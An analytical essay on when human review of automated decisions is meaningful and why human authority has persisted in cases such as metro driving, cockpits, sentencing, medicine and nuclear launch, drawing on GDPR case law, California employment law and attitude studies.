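The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under official guidance, human involvement counts only if it is more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree.

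In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued in effect that it only supplied a number, since a bank employee decided whether to lend. Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies had generally assumed a human at the last step kept them outside the rule.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted, the rule would be easy to get around and applicants might never learn how the score worked, because the agency wouldn't have to tell them and the lender usually wouldn't know. Such scoring is now unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised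 by law or based on explicit consent. Safeguards must also apply, including the right to have a person intervene.

The ruling's standard is how much the score influences the outcome, with no set percentage. A bank that studied every file and nearly always agreed with the score might look much like one that studied none. That is defensible in a law meant to protect applicants, who are refused either way. But the standard doesn't test whether a reviewer is any good, and the same problem returns later, when an applicant uses the right to human intervention. Green notes that this right also leaves people to ask for help after the decision has harmed them.

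### The case for a veto that is rarely used

A veto can change decisions even when nobody uses it. In baseball, where an automated system can overrule the umpire if a player challenges a call, umpires' strike zones moved towards the automated one although players challenge few calls. When a doctor reviews software's decisions, the company that tunes the software might make it more careful, but only if the doctor catches errors often enough to worry the company.

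Delay has some value even if the person adds no insight. A short wait might have saved the Tornado, though the same delay could be fatal against a real missile. A timer could have provided the wait more cheaply, but a person can also use the time to telephone someone.

The last benefit is that someone has to answer for the result. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. This is a good reason to keep a named person, provided that the person has the time, information and training to act on the responsibility. Otherwise, the person becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the failures of a system they had little control over.

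### How to tell a working veto from an empty one

The most direct test is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. About 100 planted errors would measure the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. The planted errors should therefore be rare or confined to a simulator. If one case in 100 contained a planted error, the test would need 10,000 cases, which a national screening programme could easily supply but a single judge could not.

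An employer should also hide the machine's answer in a random sample of cases until the person has decided. This shows whether the person still has the skill, and it separates mistakes caused by bad advice from those the person would have made anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee breast radiologists, counted an error as automation bias only when it matched the AI's wrong answer. That is better than counting every error, but some trainees might have made the same mistake unaided. Deciding first may also improve the work, since Green cites experiments in which it helped people use an algorithm's advice.

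Records of ordinary work can supply the rest of the evidence if they show how long each review took, what the reviewer opened besides the recommendation, and how a sample of both approvals and overrides turned out. Outcomes are difficult to check for loans, as for bail, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

The effort an override takes also matters. Allegheny County required written reasons and a supervisor's approval to override its screening tool. That may discourage careless overrides, but a tired official will tend to agree with the tool if doing so takes only one click. Asking for reasons in a random sample of decisions that follow the tool would narrow the difference in effort.

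## Which features kept human authority in place

The quality of the human check can't fully explain why people still hold these decisions, because a reviewer who rarely catches an error may keep the job for as long as one who catches many. The table grades the seven cases on six features that might help explain it. "Strong" means that the feature gave someone a serious reason or means to keep the person, whether or not it worked. The last column concerns how many separate institutions must agree to remove the person.

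| Case | Unions | Liability | Symbolism | Catastrophic stakes | Conversion cost | Bodies that must consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro drivers | Strong: can stop the service | Weak: the operator pays either way | Weak: riders accept driverless lines elsewhere | Weak: a crash can kill dozens | Strong: old platforms and tunnels | Weak: the operator and its funders |
| Second airline pilots | Strong: can ground flights | Weak: the captain answers anyway | Weak: passengers can't see who is resting | Strong: a crash can kill hundreds | Weak: new cockpit equipment | Strong: regulators at both ends of a route |
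| Sentencing judges | Absent: no union | Weak: appeals, but no lawsuits | Strong: punishment in open court | Absent: one defendant at a time | Absent: the arithmetic is cheap | Strong: legislatures and constitutional courts |
| People who order nuclear launches | Absent: no union | Absent: no realistic lawsuit | Weak: hard to tell from stakes | Strong: millions of deaths | Absent: governments don't plead cost | Weak: few bodies, but the leader can refuse |
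| Physicians | Weak: lobby more than they strike | Strong: patients can sue whoever signs | Weak: patients accept some automated tests | Absent: one patient at a time | Weak: records are hard to connect | Strong: states, federal agencies and insurers |
| Lift operators | Strong: could empty office towers | Weak: the owner paid either way | Weak: nervous riders still rode | Absent: few people in each car | Weak: one building at a time | Absent: the owner decided alone |
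| Sports officials | Weak: umpires had a contract, line judges didn't | Absent: a bad call injures nobody | Weak: the French Open keeps judges on principle | Absent: a point or a pitch | Weak: cameras were already in use | Weak: the organiser, and in baseball a union |

Several of these grades are debatable, but no column cleanly separates the five jobs that lasted from the two that didn't. The last column comes closest.

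### Unions

A union can keep a person in place by threatening a strike that would cost more than automation would save, or by getting the job written into a contract so that management can't remove anyone without the union's agreement. New York's subway conductors are the best example, since little besides bargaining seems to protect them. Lift operators, whose job vanished despite repeated strikes, count against the union explanation, as do judges, who kept their authority without a union.

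A strong union doesn't always save jobs from automation. Two American dockworkers' unions had the power to close ports, but they used it differently. In 1960 the union on the Pacific coast let employers bring in labour-saving machinery in return for about $5 million a year, paid into a fund for pensions and guaranteed earnings. The union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and then won a contract that kept a ban on fully automated terminals.

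Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found in a 2023 study that European workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots and other advanced technologies. This wider evidence also gives little support to the idea that organised workers generally keep machines out. The finding is a correlation. Organised workers may cost more, which gives an employer a reason to automate, or they may make the change easier to negotiate.

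Unions that cannot stop a technology themselves can ask a legislature for help. California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", limits how employers may use software to discipline or fire people. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it and the state's chamber of commerce led the opposition, according to Mondaq (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions, as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) explains. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate it, the employer can't use it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example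 of software that flags a worker as chronically absent when the file shows protected leave. The Act doesn't define "primarily", so an employer can argue that its managers didn't rely primarily on the result.

The unions had to accept a smaller law than they wanted. A 2025 version passed the Assembly 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Newsom vetoed it as "overly broad", Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. The earlier bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and required employers to give notice before using such a system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

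The new Act protects a manager's authority to fire people. It is odd for unions to defend that authority, but it makes sense if managers are more open to argument than software. The Act gives workers in California a right to a human decision about misconduct, though it does not stop employers from replacing them with machines. A companion law requires only that notices of mass layoffs identify the jobs being automated and the technology involved.

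### Liability

Courts need someone to compensate an injured person, and they want the threat of having to pay to make people more careful. Software has no money and can't be deterred by a lawsuit, so courts look for a person or company behind it. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. If a doctor signed a prescription, a court can ask what a careful doctor would have done.

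If nobody reviewed the decision, the injured person may have to bring a claim about the product, and will usually have to show a defect. That is difficult with statistical software, because a program that makes an error may still be working as its maker said it would. The regulator approved the retinal program IDx-DR knowing that it had missed about 13% of diseased patients in its trial.

A maker can avoid this problem by promising to pay for errors. The decision about whether to keep a human reviewer then becomes partly a calculation. Let *q* be the chance that one use of the software causes harm, *L* the average payout, *k* the share of harms a reviewer would prevent, and *w* the cost of one review. Without a reviewer the maker expects to pay *qL* per use. With one it expects to pay *w* + (1 − *k*)*qL*, so the reviewer saves it money only if

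*w* < *kqL*

Suppose the software harms one patient in 10,000, the average payout is $500,000, and a reviewer would prevent half the harms. A review is then worth up to $25 to the company, so paying $10 for one makes financial sense. If the company's terms limit damages to $200, as Doctronic's did for prescription renewals in Utah, the review is worth one cent. The danger to patients is the same, but the company has little financial reason left to pay a reviewer.

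An insurer that accepts the risk will set a price and conditions, which might include a human reviewer. As it gains experience of claims, it can lower the price or drop the reviewer requirement without a decision by a court or legislature. But insurance can cover only financial liability, not a prison sentence or the loss of a medical licence, so lawmakers have to change the rules about personal fault themselves.

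British law still requires someone to be answerable for an automated car, but it no longer has to be the person in the car. A 2018 Act makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. A 2024 Act makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives. Under the same Act, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for most driving offences while the system is in control.

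Medicine best fits the explanation that humans kept authority because of liability. Utah had to promise not to discipline the doctors named on automated prescriptions before those doctors could stop reviewing each one. Judges are the clearest counterexample, because they still decide cases even though nobody can sue them for their rulings. Removing the liability obstacle also isn't enough, since the maker of IDx-DR accepted liability and few clinics used the product.

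### Symbolism, and what people say about machine judges

If people object to what delegating a decision to a machine expresses, a more accurate machine should change few minds. The best support for this view comes from a Quebec court that annulled an arbitration award and held that the parties were entitled to a person's decision even if the result was the same. French drivers who lose their licences without seeing a judge are a good counterexample.

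The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2018) tested the objection directly in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, using online experiments, most with about 240 people from the United States and Canada. Each participant read about either a person or a machine making a decision and rated how permissible this was, from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Person decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
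| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery; the patient dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery; the patient recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses its target and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Participants rated a machine whose patient recovered slightly lower than a doctor whose patient died, although those ratings come from separate experiments. Participants thought machines were less able to think and feel, which statistically explained part of the gap in ratings. Giving the machine an expressive voice and having it claim emotions did not make it more acceptable.

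The researchers also asked 100 people who should decide on the surgery. Only 4 chose the machine, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the machine, which is roughly the arrangement courts and hospitals have adopted.

The machine's accuracy mattered much more when people could compare it directly with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95%, 72% did. But when each participant read about only one of them, the higher success rate made no significant difference. This may help explain why automation went further in tennis than in sentencing. Spectators saw the line judge's call and the camera's answer within seconds, while a defendant sees one judge and never learns what the alternative would have been.

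*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) studied fairness instead of permissibility. In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read one story in which John Smith lost a legal decision. He failed to get a refund on a $2,500 camera, was denied bail on a drugs charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories differed in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether Smith had a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow the reasoning. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent.

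On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure an average of 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap was not reliably larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera refund, which weakens the idea that punishment especially needs a human judge. The kind of case also affected ratings more than the kind of judge did, as participants rated the human procedure more than a point fairer for the sentence than for the refund.

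A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a fairness gap of 0.58 between the human judge and the machine. A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29, and understandable reasoning raised it by 0.30. A machine that offered both should therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But a human judge who offered both would gain about as much, and so would still seem fairer than the machine.

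In an analysis they treated as exploratory, Chen and colleagues also found that participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than their beliefs about whether the judge understood Smith or let him speak. If that is right, much of what looks like symbolism is doubt about the machine's competence, which better evidence could reduce. But participants had already read that the algorithm was very accurate, so a favourable description alone didn't convince them.

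Newer work suggests that a small human role may satisfy people. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. Adding a human judge who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say removed the human–AI fairness gap overall, even when the judge barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a bad system look legitimate.

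### Whether people act on the aversion

In these experiments, people judge stories about strangers. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) cites older behavioural economics research in which the attitudes people reported on questionnaires did not predict what they did.

Reviews of research on attitudes to AI have mixed findings. One review of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, described by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and don't need it to treat them as individuals. Line calls meet both conditions, but criminal sentencing doesn't meet the second, because a sentence is supposed to fit the offender. Another review, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know*, found that people strongly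 prefer human advice when they have to act on it, and that the preference fades when they are only bystanders. This suggests that studies using hypothetical scenarios could understate the aversion to AI. However, according to a second-hand summary on Podbean, a third review found less aversion in field studies and in studies that measured behaviour.

The historical cases mostly support the view that people get used to the machine. Nervous passengers kept riding lifts without operators, and driverless metros carry crowds. But use is weak evidence of preference when people have no alternative, as with passengers in a tower with only one lift, or defendants who can't take their cases to another kind of court.

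Public disapproval also doesn't necessarily stop an institution from using automation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, reports a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans found automated risk scores for parole unacceptable and 42% found them acceptable. American parole boards were already using such scores. Opinion probably matters most where people can take their business elsewhere or vote on the question, and prisoners seeking parole can do neither.

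### High stakes can favour either side

Suppose a person makes a serious error in a share *h* of cases and a machine in a share *m*, and each error does harm *L*. The person is the safer choice when

*hL* < *mL*

A wrong decision does the same harm whether a person or a machine makes it, so the choice between them depends on which makes fewer errors. If the machine makes fewer, higher stakes strengthen the case for using it. In the surgery example, a machine with a 95% success rate would get 20 more decisions right in every 100 than a doctor with a 75% rate, and that difference matters more for a child's life than for a camera refund.

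High stakes also favour keeping a person in charge because nobody may know the machine's error rate, particularly if the event is as rare as a nuclear attack. The machine's errors may also be worse than a person's, or may happen together. If 1,000 doctors each make a mistake in one case in 1,000, their mistakes are scattered, but a faulty update to software that they all use could harm far more patients in a single day, even if the average number of errors were the same.

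High stakes seem to keep a person in charge when acting wrongly would be much worse than waiting and nobody can safely test the machine. Nuclear launch is the best evidence that stakes matter, since governments with little else in common insist on a human decision. High stakes can also have the opposite effect, as when crews let naval guns fire by themselves because their ship is in danger.

### Conversion cost and the number of consents

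An old system keeps its human operator if changing the equipment costs more than employing the operator. London's deep Tube lines are the best example. Judges are the clearest exception, because they still pass sentence even though a sentencing table needs hardly any equipment. Equipment costs also make it harder to explain why some new metro lines open with drivers.

The number of institutions that have to agree affects change even when the technology is cheap. If each body has a 70% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, four bodies will all agree with a probability of

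0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

Lifts could become automatic one building at a time because each owner could decide separately. If 1,000 owners each have a 70% chance of choosing automatic lifts, about 700 buildings will get them, and the roughly 300 owners who refuse can't stop the others. Cockpits can't change this way because a regulator that refuses to allow single-pilot flights stops every airline it supervises.

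Medicine has several of these obstacles, and legislators are adding to them. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. A Californian hospital that wanted AI to replace that judgement would now have to persuade the legislature as well as insurers and federal regulators.

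Counting the institutions that must approve a change can exaggerate its difficulty, though. Utah's prescription pilot went ahead because the state waived its own rules and the federal regulator didn't intervene. One approval can also encourage others, so the chances of each are not fully independent. For nuclear launch, the count can understate the difficulty, because few other institutions can stop a single leader who wants to keep the decision.

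### Whether anyone could say no

Many of these features seem to matter mainly when they let someone block a change. The table compares groups that objected to automation or to reduced staffing.

| Who objected | Could they block the change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lift operators' unions | No, owners could still install automatic lifts | The job almost disappeared |
| Utah's medical licensing board | No, its role was advisory | The prescription pilot continued |
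| Washington's metro union | No, the board could approve the plan without it | The board approved the plan |
| Baseball umpires' union | Partly, through its contract | Umpires kept the first call |
| New York's subway union | Partly, through its contract | Conductors stayed |
| Europe's aviation regulator | Yes, it controls the proposed rule | Two pilots stayed at the controls |

Explaining these outcomes by the winners' power risks circular reasoning, because anyone who wins looks powerful afterwards. It is better to look for that power in a statute or contract written before the dispute, and in most of these entries such a document did grant it.

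The power to block automation doesn't guarantee that a person stays in the job, because the group holding that power can give it up or trade it for something else. America's main pilots' union could have disrupted flights across the country in 1981, but it accepted an inquiry instead and lost the flight engineer's position. The Pacific dockworkers traded their power for money. A job can also survive without a defender who has a veto. Most Chinese metro trains still have drivers although China has no independent unions, and the French Open keeps its line judges because the organisers want them.

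California's unions had no veto over workplace software, so they asked the state for a rule. The governor vetoed the first bill. This fits the pattern, but it also suggests that a group with little formal power can get part of what it wants by returning with a narrower demand.

### Whether the person is cheap to keep

Human authority seems to last longer where the person costs little per user or decision. A Tube driver costs much less per passenger than a lift operator did, and a doctor's confirmation of an electrocardiogram costs only a few dollars. A president's approval adds almost nothing to the cost of a nuclear arsenal.

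Human authority can survive even when a machine is much cheaper. The sedation machine Sedasys cost far less than an anaesthetist but still failed, partly because the clinics that bought it didn't keep the savings. The cost that matters is the one borne by whoever has the power to remove the person.

This suggests that cost and consent together explain more than either does alone. Workers are most at risk of being replaced when the same organisation pays their wages, keeps the savings from replacing them and needs nobody else's permission. Lift owners met all three conditions. London's transport authority pays its drivers but needs outside money to convert to driverless operation, and European airlines pay their pilots but need a regulator's approval to leave one alone in the cockpit.

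If this explanation is right, Doctronic is likely to stop using doctors as reviewers soon after Utah permits it, because the company pays for the reviews and would keep the savings. A long delay would be evidence against the explanation, unless the company had found that the doctors were preventing expensive mistakes.

The finding about brief human review also makes its low cost a problem. If the public considers a procedure fair as soon as a person has the last word, an institution can gain approval by having someone spend a few seconds on each decision. It then has a reason to keep the person but little reason to pay for a careful check. Human authority could last for a long time this way while hardly affecting decisions.

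### What seven chosen cases cannot prove

Even if each feature were simply present or absent, six features could combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and seven cases can show at most seven of them. Nobody can tell from these cases what would happen to, say, a cheap, unionised job with low stakes and a single owner, unless one of the seven matches.

A good match could also be luck. Suppose someone assigned a feature at random to five of the seven cases. It would land on exactly the five jobs that lasted once in 21 tries. With six unrelated features assigned in this way, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is about 25%:

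1 − (20/21)⁶ ≈ 0.25

The idea about who pays and who consents is less certain than this calculation suggests, because it was formed after the cases were examined. It needs testing on jobs that were not used to form it, such as bank tellers, telephone operators and harbour pilots.

Metro drivers, second pilots and prescribing doctors have kept their authority so far, but some of them might lose it by 2040, as lift operators did. Current evidence therefore cannot distinguish features that prevent removal from those that only delay it.

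American states may soon provide a better test because they are writing different rules for similar medical software. Researchers could compare states that use the same product but have different liability, payment or consent rules. The states would still not be a random sample, since those most willing to try automation may also have the fewest doctors.
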